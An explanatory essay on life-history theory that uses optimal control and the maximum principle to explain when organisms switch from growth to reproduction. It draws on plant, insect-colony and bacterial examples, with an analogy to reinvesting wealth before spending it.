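# Growth versus reproduction in life-history theory, and what it says about accumulating resources before spending them

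## Growth, reproduction and the question about spending

Life-history theory is the part of evolutionary ecology that studies how organisms divide limited resources among growth, survival and reproduction. An organism's life history is the resulting schedule of how fast it grows, when it matures, how often it breeds, how many offspring it has each time and how long it lives. These schedules vary widely. Most Pacific salmon spend years at sea, return to a river, spawn once and die, while a wandering albatross first breeds at about ten years old and then every second year for decades.

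An annual plant gives a simple example of the central problem, which is when to switch from growth to reproduction. Every day its leaves make sugar, which can become either seeds or more leaves. New leaves increase the sugar supply on every later day. Seeds add nothing to it, but only they survive the winter. If a plant starts with one gram of leaf, each gram of leaf makes 0.4 grams of new tissue a day, and frost comes after ten days, then a plant that makes seeds from the start ends with 4 grams of them. A plant that makes leaves for seven days and seeds for three ends with about 12.6 grams, the most possible with a single switch made between days. Waiting until the last day to switch reduces the crop to 8.3 grams, and a plant that never switches leaves no seeds.

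Anyone who holds resources faces a similar choice. They can put the resources into growth, meaning size or capital that produces more resources later, or spend them on terminal values, the things they want for their own sake. Resources spent this way produce nothing further. An investor who reinvests every return until death is like a plant that makes only leaves. Biologists have studied the plant's version of the problem for more than half a century, so their results may help explain when accumulation should stop. Whether the results carry over depends on details of the biology, starting with what counts as success.

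### Two measures of fitness

Natural selection favours schedules with high fitness, and biologists measure fitness in two main ways. Lifetime reproductive output, written R₀, is the number of offspring that an individual can expect over its whole life. If l(a) is the chance of surviving to age a, and b(a) is the number of offspring at that age, then

R₀ = Σ l(a) b(a).

The other measure is r, the rate at which a population grows if all its members follow the schedule. It is the number that solves the Euler–Lotka equation:

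1 = Σ e^(−ra) l(a) b(a).

The factor e^(−ra) makes late offspring count for less. Munch (2018) explains in *Notes on Life History Theory* that this is because a newborn makes up a larger share of a small population than of the bigger one that exists some years later. If the population is constant, r is zero, the factor equals 1, and the equation reduces to R₀ = 1, meaning each individual just replaces itself.

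A type can have the higher R₀ but the lower r. Suppose an early type has two offspring at age one and dies, while a late type has three at age two and dies. The late type has the higher R₀, three against two. But in an empty habitat the early type doubles every year, so one individual becomes four in two years, while one late-type individual becomes three. The equation gives r ≈ 0.69 for the early type and r ≈ 0.55 for the late one. If the habitat then fills up until crowding kills two of every three newborns of both types, the late type leaves one surviving offspring per individual and holds steady, while the early type leaves only two-thirds of one and declines. This is why theorists commonly use r for growing populations and R₀ for stable ones.

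The rule can fail if crowding kills a fixed share of individuals in every year of life, and not only among newborns, because the late type must then survive the crowding twice before it breeds. Suppose the early type has filled the habitat, so that half of all individuals die each year. A late-type newcomer then leaves 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 offspring and fails, even though the population is stable. Avila and Lehmann's *Life-history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules with and without intergenerational energy transfers* uses a test that covers both kinds of crowding. The test computes the lifetime offspring of a rare newcomer under the conditions that the established type creates. If that number is one or less, the newcomer's lineage is certain to die out. Otherwise, it has some chance of spreading.

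The Euler–Lotka equation can also be read in financial terms. Collins, in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, quotes a 1930 passage in which the geneticist Ronald Fisher treated a birth as the loan of a life and the child's own offspring as repayments. r is then the interest rate at which the repayments exactly settle the loan. Death also discounts the future. With a constant death rate μ, the chance of reaching age a is e^(−μa), so an offspring at that age carries a weight of e^(−(r+μ)a). The discount rate in life-history theory is therefore δ = r + μ. In a population of constant size, r is zero, so the discount rate equals the death rate.

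Fisher's reproductive value measures what an individual of a given age can still be expected to contribute to later generations. If only one seed in a thousand survives to flowering age in a constant population, a plant of that age has the reproductive value of a thousand seeds. Biologists divide reproductive value into the offspring an individual has now and those it can expect later, and call the second part residual reproductive value. Schaffer (1974), in *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, showed that the best life history maximizes the sum of the two at every age. A plant that turns sugar into leaves gives up some present reproduction to raise its residual value, and it benefits only while the increase is larger than the loss.

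### Breeding once or repeatedly

Much of the early theory concerned the related question of why some species breed once and die (semelparity) while others breed many times (iteroparity). In 1954 LaMont Cole, an ecologist at Cornell University, studied it with a simplified Euler–Lotka equation that needed only three facts about an animal: its age at maturity, its birth rate and the number of times it breeds. If every individual lives to its maximum age, as Cole assumed, a species that breeds once, with a brood of four, increases in number exactly as fast as one that has a brood of three every year for ever. One extra offspring is then worth as much as endless further breeding seasons, and the puzzle of why so many species breed repeatedly became known as Cole's paradox.

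The answer lies in the deaths that Cole left out. In Munch's version a single-breeding type with b offspring multiplies each year by s_j b, where s_j is the chance that a juvenile survives to the next season. A repeat breeder has fewer offspring, b\*, but its adults survive with chance s_a, so it multiplies by s_j b\* + s_a. Breeding once is better only if

b − b\* > s_a / s_j.

When adults and juveniles survive equally well, the ratio is one and Cole's result holds. But if half the adults survive a year and only one seedling in a hundred does, the plant that breeds once needs more than fifty extra seeds to do better than the one that breeds repeatedly.

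Cole did not see this as a theory of individual advantage. Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, traces Cole's views to the Chicago zoology department, where leading ecologists held that selection acts on whole groups. For Cole, r described how fast a population could grow, and a species that put too much energy into surplus offspring would lose ground to its competitors. During the 1960s, George Williams and others persuaded most biologists that selection works chiefly within populations. Later theorists then read Cole's r as a measure of individual fitness, which Blomquist regards as a thorough reinterpretation. The control models of the 1970s take the individualist view and maximize the output of one organism, regardless of the effect on its group.

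Gadgil and Bossert (1970), in *Life historical consequences of natural selection*, gave the trade-off its general form. An organism has limited resources, and the share it devotes to breeding at a given age is its reproductive effort. They used a profit function to describe how more effort produces more offspring at that age, and a cost function to describe how it reduces survival and growth, and therefore later breeding. The shapes of the two curves determine the best strategy. If the first units of effort yield the most offspring and do the least damage, moderate effort repeated over several seasons can be best. If returns improve as effort rises, a single all-out attempt can be best, as in salmon. They also predicted that repeat breeders would increase their effort with age, and that organisms whose breeding capacity increases only slowly with size would start breeding at low effort and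 keep growing after maturity.

How often an organism breeds and when it stops growing are separate matters. An albatross breeds many times but reaches full size well before it starts. Many fish also breed many times, but they keep growing throughout. Biologists call growth determinate if it ends at maturity and indeterminate if it continues alongside reproduction.

### Growth as a control problem

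To find the best time to change over, theorists in the 1970s turned to optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. An optimal-control problem has four ingredients. The state is whatever the past has left behind, here the plant's size x. The control is what can vary from moment to moment, here the fraction u of production that goes to seeds. The payoff is the quantity to maximize, here the total amount of seed, and the horizon T is the date after which nothing more counts. If each unit of size produces k units of material per day, the plant grows at the rate

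dx/dt = (1 − u) k x,

and the payoff is the sum of u k x over all days from 0 to T. Where production is not proportional to size, a more general function f(x) replaces k x.

Today's allocation u changes tomorrow's size x, and through it the production of every later day, so we have to compare whole schedules rather than find the best u for each day separately. Dynamic programming does this by starting on the last day, where the best choice is obvious, and working backwards. The maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin instead assigns a value λ to one more unit of size at each moment, equal to the future reproduction that the unit would make possible. The choice among schedules then becomes a comparison, at each moment, between a unit of growth and a unit of seed.

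Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time or by limiting resources*, found that the best schedule for a plant with a season of known length is to put everything into vegetative growth and then, at a single moment, switch to putting everything into seeds. Theorists call this bang-bang allocation, and they call the moment of change the switch time. In Cohen's model, the switch time depends on how much each unit of leaf produces, how much of the plant's body is leaf, and how much leaf material the plant can reuse for seeds at the end. Cohen also found that when the length of the season varies at random, the best transition is gradual. A schedule in which growth and reproduction both receive resources for a period is called graded allocation.

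Other models followed quickly. Johansson, Brännström and colleagues (2018), in *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation-dependent fecundity and survival*, credit work by Taylor and colleagues in 1974 and León in 1976 with showing that diminishing returns on reproduction favour graded allocation. Models of perennials needed a further step because perennials can survive beyond the end of a season. Schaffer (1983), in *The application of optimal control theory to the general life history problem*, handled this by evaluating each season by both the offspring produced and the organism's residual reproductive value at the end.

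These models do not require plants to plan, because plants inherit their schedules with variations, and the schedules that leave more descendants become more common. The models identify the schedule that selection would favour under stated constraints, and Munch treats it as a baseline for comparison with what organisms do. Biologists can also simulate evolution directly or follow a population's genetics through time, and Munch notes that these methods often lead to the same conclusions. Optimality models are easier to analyse because they leave out individual variation and the path that evolution takes. People, unlike plants, can work out a schedule for saving and spending in advance and follow it. They can use the same calculation as advice, but it is only useful to the extent that its payoff describes what they want.

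### The comparison with wealth

The correspondence between an organism and an agent with resources runs as follows.

| Life-history model | Agent with resources | Role in the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Wealth or other productive capital | The state, x |
| Seeds | Spending on terminal values | The payoff |
| End of the season | Last chance to spend | The horizon, T |
| Death | Loss of holdings | A reason to discount the future |

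The analogy between body size and wealth fits best, because both produce more of themselves. Avila and Lehmann even call the body "somatic capital". One difference is that an investor can borrow, whereas most life-history models require an organism to consume no more than it produces at every age. Avila and Lehmann compared a model of human life under that restriction with one in which energy passes between generations, as it does among hunter-gatherers, whose children consume more than they produce for nearly two decades. With transfers, the growth phase lasted longer, and higher production later in life covered the early deficits. Access to credit can therefore change the time of the switch from growth to reproduction, even when the aim stays the same.

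Loss of holdings is a less exact match for death, because death ends an organism's production all at once, while an owner may lose part of the holdings and carry on with the rest. The end of the season has a clear counterpart only where no spending is possible after a certain date.

The row that pairs seeds with spending is the doubtful one, because a seed can grow into a plant that makes its own seeds, while resources spent on terminal values produce no further resources.

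## Why the simplest models grow first and reproduce last

A plant should stop making leaves when a gram of new leaf would produce less than a gram of seed before frost. The plant in the earlier example makes 0.4 grams of tissue a day per gram of leaf and has ten days before frost. On day seven, it can turn a gram of sugar into a gram of seed. If it makes a gram of leaf instead, that leaf produces 0.4 grams of seed on each of the three remaining days, or 1.2 grams. A gram of leaf made on day eight has only two days left and produces 0.8 grams, less than the gram of seed the plant could have made instead. That is why seven days of leaves followed by three of seeds gave the largest crop.

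This argument assumes that the plant makes only seeds after the switch, so it does not rule out schedules that mix leaves and seeds or alternate between them. Pontryagin's maximum principle rules out both kinds of schedule.

### The maximum principle

As before, x is the plant's size, k its daily production per unit of size, and u the share of production that goes to seeds. Day and Taylor (2000), in *A Generalization of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Dynamic Evolutionary Games among Relatives*, set out the principle in a form suited to life-history problems. It starts from a quantity called the Hamiltonian, which adds the payoff that the plant is earning now to the value of the growth it is making now:

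H = u k x + λ (1 − u) k x.

The first term is the rate of seed production. The second is the rate of leaf production multiplied by λ, the future seed that one more unit of size would make possible, so both terms are in units of seed. The best schedule must meet three conditions:

1. At every moment, u takes the value that makes H as large as possible.
2. λ changes at the rate dλ/dt = −∂H/∂x.
3. At the deadline, λ equals whatever a unit of final size is worth. For a plant that the frost kills, this is zero.

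The second condition is that the value a leaf loses over any short interval equals the value of what it produces in that interval. The leaf loses value as the season passes because it has less time left to work.

Collecting the terms that contain u gives

H = k x [λ + u (1 − λ)].

The graph of H against u is a straight line with slope kx(1 − λ), so its highest point is at one end. When λ is above 1, a unit of leaf is worth more than a unit of seed, so the line slopes down and the best choice is u = 0, all growth. When λ is below 1, the line slopes up and the best choice is u = 1, all seeds. An intermediate share could be best only if the line bent into a hump, as it can when each extra unit put into seeds yields less than the one before.

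This reasoning doesn't settle what happens when λ is exactly 1. The line is then flat, and every value of u does equally well. If λ stayed at 1 for several days, a period control theorists call a singular arc, the plant could mix leaves and seeds throughout and do just as well. That cannot happen in this model, because at λ = 1 the second condition gives dλ/dt = −k, so λ passes through 1 without stopping.

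The same conclusion follows without calculus. Barnes, in *Mathematical Programming for Ecological Optimization Problems*, divides the season into short steps and treats the amounts sent to growth and to seeds at each step as separate unknowns. Every equation is then linear, so the possible schedules form a solid with flat faces. A linear payoff always reaches its maximum at a corner of such a solid, and at each corner of this one the plant devotes every step entirely to either growth or seeds.

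### Solving backwards from the deadline

The principle fixes λ at the end of the season and not at the start, so the solution runs backwards. At time T, λ is zero, which is below 1, so the plant is making seeds. With u = 1 the second condition becomes dλ/dt = −k, and therefore

λ = k (T − t).

This is the seed that one unit of leaf can still produce, k per day for the T − t days that remain. Going back from the deadline, λ rises steadily and reaches 1 when T − t = 1/k. Before that moment u = 0, the second condition becomes dλ/dt = −kλ, and λ climbs exponentially the further back we go. It never returns to 1, so the plant switches only once, at

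t\* = T − 1/k.

The time 1/k is how long a unit of leaf takes to produce its own weight. If the whole season is shorter than that, no new leaf can replace the material used to grow it, and the plant should make seeds from the first day. For the plant with k = 0.4, the rule gives a switch at 7.5 days. The comparison in whole days gave seven because the plant could switch only at the end of a day.

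Suppose k = 1, T = 10 and the plant starts with one unit of size. Under the rule, it switches at time 9. A plant that switches at time s has grown to e^s and then makes e^s(10 − s) units of seed. A plant that divides production evenly between growth and seed throughout grows at half the rate and ends with e^5 − 1 units of seed.

| Schedule | Seed by time 10 |
|---|---|
| Growth until 9, then seeds | 8,103 |
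| Growth until 8, then seeds | 5,962 |
| 89% to growth throughout, the best fixed split | 906 |
| Growth until 5, then seeds | 742 |
| Even split throughout | 147 |

Switching at the halfway point loses more than 90% of the crop, and the even split loses 98%. Making seeds early reduces the crop because each seed replaces a leaf that would have multiplied. But a plant that switches only a tenth of a payback period before the best date loses about 0.5% of its seed. Natural selection can therefore be strong against schedules that are far from the best one, but very weak among those that are close to it.

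The payback period does not depend on the length of the season, so all the extra time in a longer season goes to growth. If the season lasts 20 units instead of 10, the plant grows until time 19 and still makes seeds for only one unit of time, but its crop is about 22,000 times larger. Initial size does not affect the date of the switch, since a large plant and a small one face the same exchange between a unit of leaf and a unit of seed. A higher production rate shortens the payback period and so moves the switch later.

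Lindh, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained growth flips the direction of optimal phenological responses among annual plants*, point out that the effect of a longer season on flowering time also depends on whether time is counted by date or from the start of the season. If warming adds a day to each end of the season, a plant with unlimited exponential growth should flower one day later by date but two days later counted from the start. They also show how to treat seasons in which warmth, and with it production, varies from day to day, by measuring time on a physiological clock that moves faster on productive days. In the simplest model, the plant should switch from growth to reproduction when the total production from one unit of leaf over the remaining days equals one unit.

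### Cohen's plant and the resale value of leaves

Cohen gave an exact formula for a plant that is only partly leaf and can reuse some of that leaf for seeds. Let R be the daily production per unit of leaf, L the share of the body that is leaf, and r the share of leaf weight that the plant can reuse. The best switch time is then

t\* = T − 1/(RL) + r/R.

With no reuse and a body made entirely of leaf, the switch time is T − 1/k. Stems and roots lengthen the time a body takes to produce its own weight, because a body that is half leaf produces only half as much. Reuse shortens the final phase. If R is 0.4 per day and half the body is leaf, a plant that recovers nothing should switch five days before the end, while one that recovers a quarter of its leaf weight should switch about 4.4 days before the end. In terms of the maximum principle, λ no longer falls to zero at the deadline, because the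 plant can still reuse some of its remaining leaf for reproduction.

In the extreme case, where the whole body is leaf and the plant can recover all of it, the last two terms of the formula cancel, and the best plan is to grow until the final moment and then turn everything into seed at once. Money is closer to this fully recoverable body than to a real leaf. An owner who can sell every asset at full value on the last day, and spend the proceeds that day, has no reason to start spending earlier. An owner whose capital consists of machines that nobody will buy has to stop reinvesting 1/k before the end, which is 20 years at a return of 5% a year, and spend what the machines earn. The long final phase in the simplest model therefore comes from two restrictions: growth is irreversible, and output arrives at a limited rate.

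A related case arises when growth is itself part of the payoff. Waldherr and Lindhorst (2017), in *Optimality in cellular storage via the Pontryagin Maximum Principle*, analysed a cell that can make enzymes, which speed up all later production, or storage compounds, which do not. Both count as biomass, and the payoff is the amount of biomass added up over the whole period. Suppose that a unit of enzyme can make k_E units of new enzyme or k_M units of storage per hour, and that both products weigh the same. If storage is quicker to make, the cell should produce only enzymes until

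2 (1/k_E − 1/k_M)

before the end, and then only storage. As with the plant, the length of the final phase does not depend on the horizon, provided that the horizon is long enough to include it. The factor of 2 appears because biomass made early counts for longer. If enzymes are quicker to make than storage, the cell should never switch, since growing is then the fastest way of adding biomass as well as the best investment.

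Cohen also considered seasons that end because the soil runs out of water. This kind of limit can make it better to reproduce from the start. Suppose the soil holds enough water for 100 grams of production and nothing else ever ends the season. Each gram of new leaf takes water that could have produced a gram of seed, so a plant that makes no new leaves gets the full 100 grams of seed, though more slowly than a larger plant would. Growth speeds up production without raising the total, so it helps only if speed matters, for instance because neighbours or evaporation would otherwise take the water. Waldherr and Lindhorst found a similar result for their cell. It is best to make storage from the start if the nutrient runs out before the end of the period, the period is long enough, and enzymes use more of the nutrient per unit of weight than storage does.

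### Workers first, queens last

In 1976 Stephen Macevicz and George Oster applied the same reasoning to insect societies. Colonies of many wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees last one year. A mated queen founds the colony alone in spring and raises workers, which collect food for more brood. Before the colony dies, it also raises new queens and males, together called sexuals. Only the new queens survive the winter to found their own colonies. Workers correspond to a plant's leaves and sexuals to its seeds.

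Mitesser and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, restate the model in steps of one day. Each worker can provision c brood cells a day and survives to the next day with probability q. The colony divides its effort between raising workers and raising sexuals, and its fitness is the number of sexuals it has raised by the end of the season. If every season has the same length, the colony does best by raising only workers at first and then switching to only sexuals. Higher worker productivity (c) and survival (q) both delay the switch. *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis built on the same kind of model, puts the switch at about one generation before the end of the season if returns on investment are constant.

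For the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, Mitesser and colleagues estimate from field observations near Würzburg, Germany, that a season has about 50 foraging days and that each worker produces 3.2 offspring over a three-week working life, or 0.15 a day. At that rate a worker replaces itself in just under seven days, so the rule T − 1/k puts the switch at about day 43. Allowing for the workers' daily death rate of roughly 5% moves the switch a day or two earlier. The full model gives about 40 sexuals per colony, which is typical for that population.

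The timing of births within the colonies fits the model less well. Daily records from five *L. malachurum* colonies show a period when workers and sexuals are produced together. Mitesser and colleagues cite reports of similarly gradual change in other sweat bees, in bumblebees and in wasps, and note that the entomologist Albert Greene pointed out the mismatch in the 1980s. The thesis used the model to explain two species whose colonies do switch suddenly, the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* and the Oriental hornet *Vespa orientalis*. It also found that diminishing returns could make raising both kinds of brood at once the best strategy. Other possible explanations for the overlap are colony growth that slows as numbers rise, and conflict between queen and workers over which brood to raise.

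The buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, lies somewhere in between. Lopez-Vaamonde and colleagues (2009) reared colonies from wild-caught queens and described the order the model predicts, with workers first and sexuals afterwards. According to Holland and colleagues (2013), a queen has a well-defined switch point, changing over about eight days from laying diploid eggs, which become females, to haploid eggs, which become males. Eight days is short in a colony cycle that runs from spring to late summer. But this change doesn't exactly match the switch in the model, because diploid eggs can become either workers or new queens. Finding when the colony stops investing in workers therefore requires tracking what the female larvae become.

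Insect colonies fit the predicted order, growth before reproduction, better than the predicted abrupt switch. Mitesser and colleagues note that hardly any species has detailed enough counts, so it is unclear how many colonies come close to a clean switch.

### A switch inside bacteria

A laboratory experiment on the bacterium *Escherichia coli* showed a sharper change, although in a different kind of investment. Bacteria moved to fresh food often stop growing for a while before they multiply, a delay known as the lag phase. To study what cells do during this delay, Madar, Dekel and colleagues (2013), in *Promoter activity dynamics in the lag phase of Escherichia coli*, kept cells for 48 hours in a medium with glucose and amino acids, until growth stopped. They then moved the cells to a medium in which the sugar arabinose was the only carbon source. To live on arabinose, a cell needs proteins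 to take it in and break it down, and these cells had few of them.

Each bacterial strain carried a gene for a fluorescent protein controlled by one promoter, a stretch of DNA that turns a gene on, so the brightness of the cells tracked the activity of that promoter. A robot started the cultures at staggered times so that a single plate held cells at many stages, up to 15 hours after the transfer. The team measured the size and brightness of individual cells.

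The cells did not grow for about three hours. During that time the promoters for arabinose proteins became steadily more active, and the signal from the main one doubled about every 92 minutes, rising some 60-fold by the first cell divisions. Promoters for ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, and for making amino acids showed no appreciable rise until the cells began to lengthen, even though the new medium contained no amino acids. Of 140 other promoters surveyed, only one, which responds to oxidative stress, reproducibly more than tripled its signal during the delay. Cells that were moved to fresh glucose and amino acids started growing at once.

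Madar and colleagues compared this with the solution of a control problem. Let P be the level of arabinose proteins, M the cell's biomass and u the share of resources that goes to biomass. Then

dP/dt = (1 − u) ν P and dM/dt = u μ M P/(1 + P),

where ν and μ are the maximum growth rates of the proteins and the biomass. The cell's task is to double its biomass as soon as possible. The Hamiltonian is again linear in u, and the solution is to make only arabinose proteins for a time

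τ = (1/ν) ln(ν ln 2 / (μ P₀)),

where P₀ is the starting level, and then to make biomass. A cell that starts with less protein should spend longer on the first phase. The second phase lasts 1/ν + (ln 2)/μ whatever the starting level, just as a plant's seed-making period is the same in long and short seasons. Above a certain starting level the first phase disappears, which could explain the immediate growth on glucose.

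The match in timing is weaker than the match in order. Madar and colleagues worked out P₀ from the three-hour delay rather than measuring it, so the length of the first phase is not an independent test of the model. The second phase is closer to an independent test. The model gives about three hours, but the cells took 5.4 ± 1.2 hours, a gap that Madar and colleagues suggest might come from differences between individual cells. The experiment also concerns building up a bottleneck before general growth, so it supports investing first in whatever limits later production but has little bearing on when an organism should breed.

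The gap in the maximum principle matters in a more detailed model of bacteria. *Dynamical Allocation of Cellular Resources as an Optimal Control Problem* (Giordano, Mairet and colleagues, 2016) studies a cell that moves from poor food to rich food and must divide its materials between enzymes that process nutrients and machinery that makes proteins. It needs both to grow. The best schedule starts with all-or-nothing switches but ends in a singular arc, with a steady mixture of the two. The Hamiltonian is linear in this model as well, so linearity alone does not guarantee a pure bang-bang schedule.

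### Moving the flowering date

Annual plants allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can change when some of them flower. Cocklebur (*Xanthium canadense*) starts to flower when the days become short, whatever its size. *Physiological constraints on reproductive allocation in monocarpic species* (Hirose 2008) summarizes a study in which artificial day lengths made some plants flower earlier than normal and others later. Both groups produced less reproductive tissue than plants that flowered at the natural time, as we would expect if the natural date is close to the best one.

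The simplest model can also be tested without estimating k. A plant that switches at the right time has size x and makes kx units of seed a day for 1/k days, so its seed crop weighs as much as its body did at the switch. The ratio of seed to body is above 1 if the plant switches too early and below 1 if it switches too late. Cocklebur followed this pattern, with the ratio of reproductive to vegetative mass highest in the plants that flowered early, lower in those that flowered naturally, and lowest in those that flowered late.

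A 1991 experiment in the same series measured these errors by growing cocklebur in sand with high or low levels of nutrients. The well-fed plants ended with a ratio of 1.10 and flowered two days before their calculated best date, which reduced their yield by 0.1%. The poorly fed plants had a ratio of 0.63 and flowered ten days after theirs, which reduced their yield by 2.3%. The losses were small because yield changes little around the best flowering date. But the plants responded to nutrients in the wrong direction. Poorly fed plants produce less per gram, so they have a longer payback period and should flower first, but they flowered last. Cocklebur seems to use day length as a rule of thumb that suits the fertile ground where it commonly grows, and it does not appear to adjust toward the new best date when conditions change.

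Other results in Hirose's summary conflict with the model's assumptions. Extra carbon dioxide made cocklebur grow larger without increasing its reproductive yield, because its seeds are rich in nitrogen, which was in short supply. The model treats a gram of leaf and a gram of seed as interchangeable, which they are not in such a plant. In natural stands, plants that germinated late had a higher ratio of reproductive to vegetative mass than those that germinated early. In the simplest model, the ratio is the same for both because they have the same last date. One possible reason for the difference is that small plants produce more per gram than large ones, whose leaves shade each other.

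Flowering time can also evolve within a few generations, as it did to escape drought in a study of field mustard, *Brassica rapa*, cited by Lindh and colleagues. This makes it reasonable to compare plants with a calculated optimum, although it does not show that they have reached it. Observers also have to decide what counts as the switch. Lindh and colleagues use the start of the reproductive phase, and warn that the first flower may be a poor guide to when flowering peaks.

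The model does worst with plants that live for many years. Wenk and Falster (2015), in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, collected 34 studies that gave some indication of how perennials divide surplus energy between growth and reproduction as they get larger. A few species switched abruptly from growth to reproduction. Most shifted gradually, and the largest share of surplus energy that a species ever gave to reproduction ranged from a tenth to all of it. These shares are hard to measure because flowers, fruit and other supporting tissues can make up 15% to 99% of what a plant puts into reproduction, and a study that weighs only seeds will miss them. But measurement error does not explain why a tree keeps growing for decades after its first fruit, when the model predicts that growth should stop. The simplest model assumes proportional production,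 lossless growth and a fixed deadline, which leaves out much of what such a tree faces.

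## How death rates and diminishing returns set the switch

Grazing, disease and storms can kill a plant on any day of the season. A dead plant's leaves produce nothing more, but the seeds it has already shed can still grow, so the risk of death is a reason to start making seeds sooner. How much sooner depends on how the risk compares with the plant's production rate.

### Adding a discount rate

In the discounted version of the model, seeds made t days from now carry a weight of e^(−δt), where δ is the death rate plus the population's growth rate. If λ counts future seed at its value on the day in question, the Hamiltonian keeps its form, but λ now changes at the rate dλ/dt = δλ − ∂H/∂x. While the plant makes only seeds, this becomes dλ/dt = δλ − k. Since λ is zero at the deadline, its value with τ days left is

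λ = (k/δ)(1 − e^(−δτ)).

The formula adds up the k units of seed that one unit of leaf makes each day, with later days counting for less. The plant should switch when λ falls to 1, which happens when the time left is

τ = −ln(1 − δ/k)/δ.

For a plant with k = 1, the results are as follows.

| Discount rate δ | Time left at the switch | Most seed that a unit of leaf can yield, however long the season |
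|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 1.11 |
| 1 or more | Growth never pays | 1.00 or less |

When δ is close to zero, the plant switches 1/k before the end, as in the simplest model. Once δ reaches k, growing never improves the plant's expected reproduction, because a unit of leaf works, on average, for no longer than it takes to produce its own weight. A moderate death rate has little effect. For the plant that makes 0.4 grams a day per gram of leaf, a daily death rate of 10% moves the best switch from day 7.5 to about day 7.1, and a rate of 30% moves it to day 5.4.

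The switch to reproduction comes at the same time whether, each day, caterpillars eat a tenth of the leaves or a grazer kills a tenth of the plants, because a new unit of leaf has the same expected output in both cases. The formula assumes that related plants die independently of one another. Risks that strike a whole lineage at once need a different calculation.

### Diminishing returns and final size

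Large organisms usually gain less production from each extra gram than small ones do, because leaves shade one another and larger bodies need more energy for upkeep. Life-history models therefore often make production proportional to size raised to a power below one, such as f(x) = x^(3/4). The slope f′(x), the extra production from one more unit of size, then falls as the organism grows.

Suppose that no season's end limits reproduction. At discount rate δ, a steady flow is worth 1/δ times its rate, so one more unit of size is worth f′(x)/δ units of reproduction. The organism should grow until

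f′(x) = δ

and then put everything into reproduction. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive the same condition as a case of a more general rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to act when the two rates are equal. Here, the reward is the rate at which the organism could reproduce if it stopped growing now. That rate is f(x), and in an organism that puts all its production into growth, f(x) rises at the proportional rate f′(x). Where production is proportional to size, f′(x) equals k at every size, so the rule gives no stopping point.

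With f(x) = x^(3/4), the best final size is (0.75/δ)^4. A discount rate δ of 0.1 gives a size of about 3,160, and a rate of 0.2 gives about 198. Doubling δ therefore cuts the final size by a factor of 16. The effect is this large because returns diminish slowly, so the organism must be much smaller for another unit of size to add twice as much production.

The loss from stopping growth at the wrong size is less dramatic. An organism that starts at size 1 takes 11 units of time to reach 198 and 26 to reach 3,160. If the death rate is 0.1 and the population is constant, an organism that stops growing at 198 still gets 56% of the best possible lifetime reproduction. If the death rate is 0.2, one that keeps growing to 3,160 gets only 40%, because only about one in 180 survives to that size.

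A deadline can stop growth earlier. With time τ left, the switch comes when (f′(x)/δ)(1 − e^(−δτ)) = 1, which combines the two results. Diminishing returns on size leave the Hamiltonian linear in u, so the allocation is still bang-bang. They explain why growth stops without a deadline, but not why a tree fruits and grows in the same years.

### When size gives protection

Many animals become safer as they grow too large for some of their predators. *An Optimization Model Based on Vitality* represents this with a death rate of b/ψ + c, where ψ is body size adjusted for how well the cells work. Growth reduces the first term but not the constant risk c. In this model, growing past the size at which net production peaks can be worthwhile if the gain in survival makes up for the lost production.

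The stopping rule changes accordingly. Let μ(x) be the death rate at size x, and s(x) the proportional rate at which growth is lowering it. In a constant population, an organism should keep growing while

f′(x) + s(x) > μ(x).

A higher death rate usually lowers the best final size, but it can raise it if larger animals are protected from the added danger. With f(x) = x^(3/4) and a death rate of 0.2 at every size, the best final size is 198. If the death rate rises to 0.3 at every size, the best final size drops to 39. If it rises to 0.3 only below size 250 and stays at 0.2 above, the best final size rises to 250, because an animal that grows that large escapes the extra danger. In that case, stopping at 250 is only slightly better than stopping at 39.

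Ledder, Logan and Joern (2004), in *Dynamic energy budget models with size-dependent hazard rates*, show why a constant death rate is a poor assumption for many wild animals. Their model animal gains energy in proportion to its surface area, spends energy on upkeep in proportion to its volume, and switches completely from growth to reproduction at a chosen length. If the death rate is a constant b, in the model's units of time, the best adult length is

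2f/(3 + b),

where f is food quality and 1 is the greatest length possible on ideal food. A higher death rate gives a smaller adult. It also shortens the growth period so much that the chance of surviving to maturity never falls below 13%, however dangerous the environment. Ledder and colleagues note that this is far too high for most wild cold-blooded animals.

The problem disappears if danger falls steeply with size. Ledder and colleagues compared a constant death rate of 4 with one that starts at 20 for newborns and falls as they grow. Their equations give a best adult length of 29% of the maximum under the constant rate and 51% under the falling one. When predators mostly take small prey, the best adult size can stay large even as the chance of reaching it approaches zero. But if enough predators can also take large animals, the best size shrinks towards zero as the danger to small ones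 increases.

### Why extra deaths may change nothing

A higher death rate does not always raise δ, because δ also includes the population's growth rate. Suppose the yearly death rate rises by 0.1 at every age in a population with no limits on its growth. The growth rate r then falls by 0.1, so δ and the best time to mature stay the same.

No population can grow for ever, so the effect of extra deaths depends on how crowding limits numbers. In *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017) modelled animals that divide their resources among growth, repair and reproduction. They looked for the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which no rare alternative can outcompete once nearly all the animals follow it. If crowding reduces survival equally at every age, extra deaths thin out the population, fewer animals die from crowding,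 and the two changes cancel. If crowding instead reduces fertility or juvenile survival, thinning doesn't help adults survive, so their death rate stays higher and the ESS is to mature earlier and put less into repair.

Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002), in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*, summarize the predictions of several such models.

| Which animals suffer extra deaths | What limits the population | Change in age at maturity |
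|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Nothing | Earlier |
| Juveniles only | Nothing | Later |
| All ages equally | Nothing | None |
| All ages equally | Crowding that affects juveniles | Earlier |
| All ages equally | Crowding that affects all ages | None |

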